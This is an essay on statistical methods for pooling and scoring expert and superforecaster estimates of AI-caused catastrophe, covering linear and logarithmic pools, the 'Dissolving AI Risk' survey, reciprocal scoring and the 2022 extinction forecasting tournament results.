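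These differences follow from general theorems. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more outcomes, only linear pools give the same answer whether the researcher merges outcomes before or after pooling. The proof assumes that the group gives 0% to anything that all its members give 0%. Logarithmic pools have a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. When public evidence arrives, updating each member's forecast and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion, mentions this as the main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds. A linear pool has this property only if one person gets all the weight, so no rule that combines several people's forecasts can have both advantages.

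Pettigrew and Weisberg use two coin tosses to illustrate how logarithmic pools handle evidence. You and a colleague initially agree on the probabilities of the four possible sequences. You see the first toss land heads, and your colleague sees the second land tails. After you both update, the logarithmic pool gives heads–tails a probability of 100%, as it should, while the linear pool gives it only a third.

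They doubt that this is a strong argument for geometric pooling. Other rules pass the same test, including one based on harmonic means. Your colleague would also have to tell you the probability of every sequence, when it would be easier to say what happened. And if the two of you started with different probabilities, the geometric pool blends those as well as your evidence, which you may not want. This last problem is serious for AI risk, where people's starting probabilities probably account for much of the disagreement.

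Either pool of full forecasts is coherent, because it is a single set of probabilities. Researchers should therefore collect each person's full forecast, pool the forecasts once, and calculate every other figure from the result. Averages for the separate steps are still useful for showing where people disagree, but researchers should not multiply them together.

### Medians that contradict each other

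Medians can be incoherent even if everyone in the group is coherent. Add a third forecaster, Zara, who also believes that U needs c.

| | P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Yan | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Zara | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **40%** | **8%** |

The median forecasts are 50% for c, 40% for U given c, and 8% for U, but the first two imply that P(U) is at least 20%. Zara gave the median answer for both c and U given c, and the highest answer for U. The medians also imply a relative risk of 5, but an event with a 50% chance can at most double the risk. A researcher who checked only these medians might conclude that the forecasters had made a mistake.

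The median is still a good summary of the answers to any single question, especially when a few people give extreme answers. It is also practical for small risks, because the median person is the same whether the survey records probabilities, odds or "1 in X" (at least when the number of people is odd). But anyone who publishes medians for P(c), P(U|c) and P(U) should warn readers not to combine them.

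### "Dissolving AI Risk"

A much-debated estimate from 2022 depends on the order of pooling. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Alex Bates, a health economist who posted the essay under the name Froolow, put the community's best guess for the risk of a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He got 18.7% when he instead pooled the answers to each step of the argument and then multiplied the results.

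Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises into survey questions conditional on AGI being built. He recruited 42 people through online communities interested in existential risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He combined their answers using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each of 5,000 synthetic forecasts, a computer took each step in turn, picked a respondent's answer at random, and multiplied the answers together. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gave 1.6%.

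With only Xi and Yan as respondents, the computer would produce four products equally often: 8%, 40%, 1% and 5%. The 40% combines Xi's P(c) with Yan's P(U|c), and neither of them would accept it. The average of the four is 13.5%, the same as we got by averaging each step. A reader pointed out that the two methods always agree with enough draws, so the simulation wasn't needed to find the arithmetic mean. Bates checked, got 9.74%, and thought missing answers explained the small difference.

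Bates attributes the low figure of 1.6% to how probabilities multiply. One very low answer pulls the product down, and a very high answer at another step can't bring it back up, since multiplying by 100% changes nothing. This is correct, but 18.7% is a misleading comparison. Suppose a chain has two steps, and at each of them half the respondents say 10% and half say 99%. The geometric mean of the odds is 77% at each step, and the steps multiply to 59%. Multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 22%. With ordinary averages, the result is 30% in either order. An answer of 99% raises the geometric mean of odds much more than 90% would, although the two have nearly the same effect in a product. Much of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from taking this mean at different stages in the two calculations. Bates admitted in the comments that changing the method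 partway through was "a tiny bit naughty".

Several readers objected that 1.6% does not represent fair betting odds. One of them, who worked at the FTX Foundation, imagined a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, which would mean turning it down. Another reader noted that the essay gave a 7.6% chance to worlds where the risk was above 35%, which alone makes the overall risk at least 2.7%.

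Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the spread of the results. He compared the situation to buying a house that has a 10% average chance of catching fire each year. The chance is 50% if a bad electrician wired the house and 1% otherwise. The buyer should find out which, because a safe house needs hardly any precautions and a dangerous one needs rewiring.

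The comparison works only if the spread represents different ways the world could be, but in the survey it represents differences between respondents. The survey wouldn't distinguish between someone who says 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and someone who says 50% because they think the outcome depends on chance. The reader from the FTX Foundation also pointed out that a spread helps to choose between policies only if it concerns things the policies can't change.

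Another objection is that picking each step's answer separately ignores that some people are pessimistic about every step. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together instead raises the figure only to 2.3%, so this matters less than the choice of mean. Outliers matter more, since the figure rose to about 7% when Bates left out the most extreme 10% of answers to each question. His description suggests that he removed only low answers, which was bound to raise the figure.

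Readers also raised the multiple-stage objection, since someone who knows nothing about AI could get the same 1.6% by answering 50% to all six steps. Bates replied that people who think catastrophe could happen in many ways should publish their own model. He did narrow his conclusion to the kind of catastrophe the survey covered.

He himself reports that almost every respondent thought the risk was greater than 1.6%, so that figure is a poor summary of what the group believed. The average of respondents' own products would be a fairer summary, and a graph of those products would show the spread without including combinations that nobody holds.

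### Multiplying a group's average risk by its average relative risk

McCaslin and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they multiplied the experts' average P(U) by their average relative risk, a method that can produce probabilities above 100%. They had good reason to use ratios, because each question went to a different small group of experts, who might have been unusually worried or calm. Ratios let the researchers start every branch of their diagram from the same probability, 17%.

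To keep this advantage, the researcher can instead divide the average P(U|c) by the average P(U) among the people who answered a question, then apply that ratio to the whole group. In the earlier example, one forecaster goes from 50% to 75% and another from 1% to 10%. Averaging their individual ratios gives 5.75, while dividing the average forecasts gives 42.5/25.5, or 1.67.

Three ways of combining the superforecasters' answers about AI shutting people out of ordinary life give very different values of P(U|c). Their average P(U) was 0.25% and their average relative risk was 13.4, so the shortcut would give about 3.4%. Averaging their conditional forecasts gives about 1.5%, assuming that the seven people other than the outlier kept their original forecasts. The linear pool of full forecasts gives about 0.3%, also assuming that those seven people's views on c were unrelated to their views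 on U. The outlier would raise P(U) a hundredfold if c happened, but thought c only 0.5% likely, and so has less than half a per cent of the weight in the linear pool once c has happened.

The same issue affects the survey about combinations of four events. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probability of each combination separately from the risk given that combination, which implied a P(U) of 0.94%. The forecasts described in the report imply that the seven respondents' own P(U)s averaged at most about 0.8%. So part of the rise from 0.25% in the main survey came from the order of averaging, not from anyone changing their mind. Averaging the respondents' joint probabilities of each combination and U would have avoided this.

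### Weights from past performance

All these examples use equal weights. The best-known method for choosing unequal weights is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Researchers ask the experts test questions with numerical answers that only the researchers know. For each question, an expert gives three values and assigns probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95% to the true answer being below them. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should be below the expert's lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest value.

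If sⱼ is the actual share of answers in range j, pⱼ the expected share and N the number of questions, the researcher calculates

2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and experts with very low calibration scores get no weight. The group's forecast is a linear pool, meaning a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

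The differences in weight can be very large. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. For the first, the numbers of true answers in the four ranges are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which gives a calibration score of 0.62. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, and the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5. That gives a score of 0.00014, about 4,500 times smaller. In practice the classical model often gives most of the weight to one or two people.

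In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method. They calculated weights from most of the test questions and tried them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with narrowness. But the equal-weight forecasts were better calibrated, so the advantage came from narrower ranges.

For AI risk, the test questions would have to cover things like next year's benchmark scores or investment, and it is unclear whether skill at forecasting those carries over to forecasting extinction by 2100. Performance weights would also do little to settle the main disagreement, between experts and superforecasters, because the two groups have similar track records so far and would get similar weights. Weighting people by how coherent their answers are requires no resolved questions, but it can favour those who give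 small probabilities.

### When to report two groups separately

In McCaslin and colleagues' main survey, eight superforecasters put P(U) at 0.25% on average and 11 experts put it at 16.8%. The average of all 19 is 9.8%, but with 11 superforecasters and eight experts holding the same views, the average would have been 7.2%. Giving each group equal weight makes it 8.5%, and the geometric mean of the two groups' odds gives 2.2%. Every superforecaster was below 1% and all but one of the experts were at 5% or above, so 2.2% would represent almost nobody's opinion.

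The researchers reported the groups separately, which is the right choice when they have decided how many people of each kind to invite. The case for separate figures is even clearer for the project in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, because its 22 participants were recruited for their disagreement and their average would mainly reflect who was invited. Separate figures also make sense when few people fall between two clusters, or when the groups would react differently to the same event. A single pool loses much less information if forecasts are spread fairly evenly and the participants are a reasonable sample of one population.

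A government that has to make one decision still needs to combine the groups somehow, but it can choose the weights itself. If it gives the experts a weight of w, the linear pool is

P(U) = 16.8% × w + 0.25% × (1 − w).

Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 3%. The government should then adopt it if officials give the experts a weight of more than about 17%. Officials can debate whether the experts deserve that much weight without agreeing on an exact probability of extinction.

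The weight given to each group should change as events resolve. On average, the experts gave a 37% chance that AI would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 16%. If the government had given both groups equal weight and the event then happened, Bayes' rule would raise the experts' weight to 37/(37 + 16), or about 70%. If the event did not happen, their weight would fall to 63/(63 + 84), or about 43%.

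## Scoring forecasts whose condition or outcome may never be observed

Ana says that a warning event would raise the risk of catastrophe to 30%, but a researcher may never be able to score that forecast, for three reasons. The warning event may not happen, which would void the forecast. If it does happen, the outcome may still be decades away. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to pay her for predicting it. Ana still has good reason to answer honestly when the forecast might be void. She has less reason to when the outcome is distant, and she has a reason to answer dishonestly when the outcome is extinction.

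### When the condition fails

Suppose the researcher charges Ana a penalty equal to the squared error of her P(U|c) if c happens, and nothing if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected penalty is

**P(c) × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].**

Her report affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. P(c) shrinks the penalty but doesn't change which report is best, as long as it is above zero. The same reasoning works for every proper scoring rule. It fails if her report can influence c, for example when a regulator reads the forecasts before choosing a policy.

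A researcher might hope to learn more by scoring Ana's full forecast, which covers three outcomes: c with U, c without U, and no c. Under the logarithmic rule, her score if both c and U happen is

ln P(U and c) = ln P(c) + ln P(U|c).

If the condition c doesn't happen, the forecaster's score is ln P(not-c), which doesn't depend on P(U|c). Scoring the full forecast therefore amounts to scoring P(c) every time and P(U|c) only when c happens.

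The main problem is a shortage of data. Suppose the true risk is 5% under each of many conditions, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 20%. If the outcomes are independent, it takes about 34 scored questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. If each condition has a 10% chance of happening, the researcher has to ask about 340 questions to get 34 that can be scored. Larger prizes can make up for the weaker incentive on unlikely conditions, but they don't increase the number of outcomes available for scoring.

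Only one of Ana's two conditional forecasts can be scored. If the warning event happens, nobody will find out whether 5% was a good estimate of the risk without it. Her claim that the event makes a catastrophe six times as likely depends on both forecasts, so no single question can test it. With many questions, a researcher can check whether outcomes that people rated 30% likely under a condition followed about 30% of the time when the condition was met, and do the same for forecasts that assumed it wouldn't be. But when most conditions are unlikely, nearly all the scores come from forecasts that assumed the condition wouldn't be met. A forecaster can score very well on these and still be badly wrong about what follows a warning.

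### When nobody can collect

At 3% interest, a $100 prize payable in 2100 is worth about $11 today, which is a poor reward for a week's careful work. Ana should still report what she believes if she expects someone to collect the money.

Extinction creates a different problem, because whether she gets paid depends on the outcome itself. Suppose she will receive $100 minus $100 times her squared error. If p is now her belief about extinction and q her report, she can collect only if humanity survives, so her expected payment is

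$100 × (1 − p) × (1 − q²).

This is highest when q is zero, whatever she believes. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 50% likely and one who thinks it is 0.1% likely would both do best by reporting 0%. A void condition doesn't have this effect, because it cancels the payment whether or not U happens.

Paying in advance avoids this problem in theory. Dan, who puts the risk at 1%, could give Ana $100 now, and she or her heirs would repay it with interest if humanity survives to 2100. Given her estimate of 10%, Ana should agree to repay up to $111 plus interest, and Dan should accept anything above $101 plus interest. But over 73 years, the gap between those two sums amounts to a difference of only 0.13 percentage points in the annual interest rate. The terms they agreed on would therefore reflect their views on interest rates more than their views on extinction.

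### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and their prize shrinks with the square of their error. The organisers can score everyone as soon as both teams finish. If all the forecasters expect the others to work hard and answer honestly, each one's best guess at the other team's median is their own best estimate of the truth.

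Other stable patterns are also possible. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many will die in pandemics over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If everyone expects the others to answer zero, nobody gains by working harder. Karger and colleagues show that 500 million is the only stable answer if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and if they all expect such modelling to lead to the same number. The second assumption is doubtful for AI risk, since the two sides in FRI's adversarial collaboration were still far apart after weeks of study.

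Their formal model shows what happens when people expect to disagree. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. If t is their own estimate and m is what they expect the others to report, their best answer is

(α × t + π × m) / (α + π).

A forecaster's best answer equals her own belief, t, only if the median she expects from the other team, m, is the same. This always holds in the model, because nobody starts with an opinion and everyone receives equally unbiased evidence. But suppose Ana believes the probability is 10% and expects the other team's median to be 1%. She should report 5.5% if she cares equally about truth and the prize, and 1% if she cares only about the prize.

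The same problem arises if she knows something the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But the median won't move much unless whoever finds it persuades much of the team. The researchers also worry that forecasters might be lazy or collude with friends on the other team. They suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams and having judges rate people's explanations.

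### What the experiments tested

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another competed for the same prizes for giving the forecasts closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the winners were chosen at random.

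The reciprocal and accuracy groups were about equally accurate, with median standardised errors of −0.52 and −0.53 (lower is better), compared with −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers scored people's whole ranges instead of their middle estimates, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = .03) but still better than the control group. The reciprocal and accuracy groups spent about the same time on the survey.

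This result is encouraging, but the experiment left out the hardest part of the method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that it was much closer to "proxy scoring", in which researchers score people against a separate estimate they trust. The 17 superforecasters were competing for prizes based on what happened, so the target was tied to real outcomes. For extinction by 2100, both teams would be predicting the forecasts of people who also have no outcome to check against.

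The second experiment did use two teams predicting each other. In August 2020, about two dozen skilled forecasters estimated US deaths from Covid, first as things stood and then if the country immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were far too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

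The forecasters' policy rankings are harder to judge, since nobody observed the country under all 13 policies. According to Karger and colleagues, later studies also found that restricting large gatherings was one of the less effective measures. The forecasters' top single policy was a strict three-week stay-at-home order. Several later studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders were effective, though the orders they examined were often milder.

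The critical review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* classes reciprocal scoring as "output agreement in groups", meaning that it pays people for matching answers. In an anonymous survey after the Covid tournament, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and put the average difference at about 15%. This distortion is small, but participants had little reason to expect the other team to hold a radically different view of Covid. People forecasting AI risk would have more reason to expect such a disagreement.

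Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that such scores are only a "silver standard". They would trust these scores where using them reduces noise or bias, or helps predict events that people can check. They also propose asking each person for both their own forecast and a prediction of other people's forecasts, which FRI did later that year.

### The 2022 tournament

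The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. The organisers' advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised mixed teams and questions with horizons from under three years to more than thirty. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and discussed their reasoning with their teams. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the prize money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, such as persuasive arguments and forecasts of smaller disasters that might come first.

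For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score, so nobody had to hide a minority opinion to do well, but the score also didn't directly reward participants for making their own forecasts accurate.

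Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for extinction caused by AI. The top scorers are the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

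The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts were thus less worried about extinction than the rest of their own group. This may not be a good reason to trust them more, because there are only five top-scoring experts and their success may not reflect good judgement about AI. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another better, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

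Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did so more when events were less likely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their reciprocal scores. So some of the link between high scores and low forecasts may come from people assuming that others think as they do.

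After the tournament, FRI asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. In the tournament, the medians for extinction caused by AI were 0.225% and 2% among those who answered the later survey. Hadshar describes this as the superforecasters more than quadrupling their forecasts, but the later question asked for "the probability of human extinction" without giving a cause. The tournament medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. If people took the later question literally, the assumption that AGI had arrived may have hardly changed their forecasts.

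### The near-term questions, three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI performance, which both groups had underestimated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
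| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A typical result on its own favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by nearly 3 to 1. If the four were independent, together they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

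Even the benchmark evidence concerns the speed of AI progress, not the danger it poses. The median superforecaster gave only a 1% risk of extinction assuming AGI arrives by 2070. A forecaster with that view could admit being badly wrong about the benchmarks and still put the risk far below the experts' 3%.

The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that assumed current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and the results on those questions can't show who would recognise when an unlikely event was going to happen.

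FRI found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of long-term risk. This makes the top reciprocal scorers' low forecasts harder to interpret. If their scores reflected general forecasting skill, we might expect the people who were most accurate about real events to give lower forecasts too. But the finding is based on only 38 questions, and more will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

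### Do people update as they said they would?

Researchers can't yet check a forecast of U for 2100, but they can check whether a forecaster updates as she said she would. If Ana says her P(U) would be 30% after a warning event, and the event happens, they can ask for her new P(U). The conditional forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected can be compared only with those of a different panel, but Parry and colleagues questioned the same people before and after those people learned the result of an experiment.

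The experiment was a randomised trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

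| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant, since the percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. But chance is unlikely to explain the forecasters' error. With four successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2% to 13%, well below the predicted 27%.

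The forecasters had also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the risk given different results. The median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did (with 5% succeeding in the internet-only group), and 1.3% if half did. People therefore regarded the trial as relevant, but expected the risk to rise much less than the success rate. The forecasters predicted a median success rate of 7% for a repeat in 2026.

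The real revision looks rather small compared with this curve, where lowering the hypothetical success rate from 25% to 5% cuts the forecast risk by more than half. The real trial was a surprise of about that size for the median forecaster, who had predicted 27%, yet the median risk forecast fell by only a third and nearly half the respondents didn't change theirs. This is weak evidence that people update less than they say they would, because the curve is about newer models and some respondents had expected a low success rate all along, so they had little reason to change their forecasts. Medians can also move differently from individual forecasts.

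To settle the matter, we would need to compare each person's earlier conditional answers with their later revision. Parry and colleagues don't report such a comparison, although they wanted people to state in advance how different results would change their forecasts. They found that forecasts of the risk were closer together in the second survey. But by then respondents had seen both the trial's result and one another's forecasts, so we can't tell which of these brought the forecasts closer.

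A direct test would be fairly simple. Before the result, each person gives P(U|c) for every result that might occur. Afterwards, the researcher calculates

d = ln(new P(U) / earlier P(U|c)),

using the earlier answer for the result that did occur. If Ana had said 30% and now says 20%, d is −0.41. An average near zero would mean that people tend to move about as far as they said they would, while an average of −0.41 would mean that they typically end up at two-thirds of the forecast they had stated. The researcher should also tell only half the respondents the result at first and question everyone again at the same time, since other news might have changed their forecasts in the meantime.
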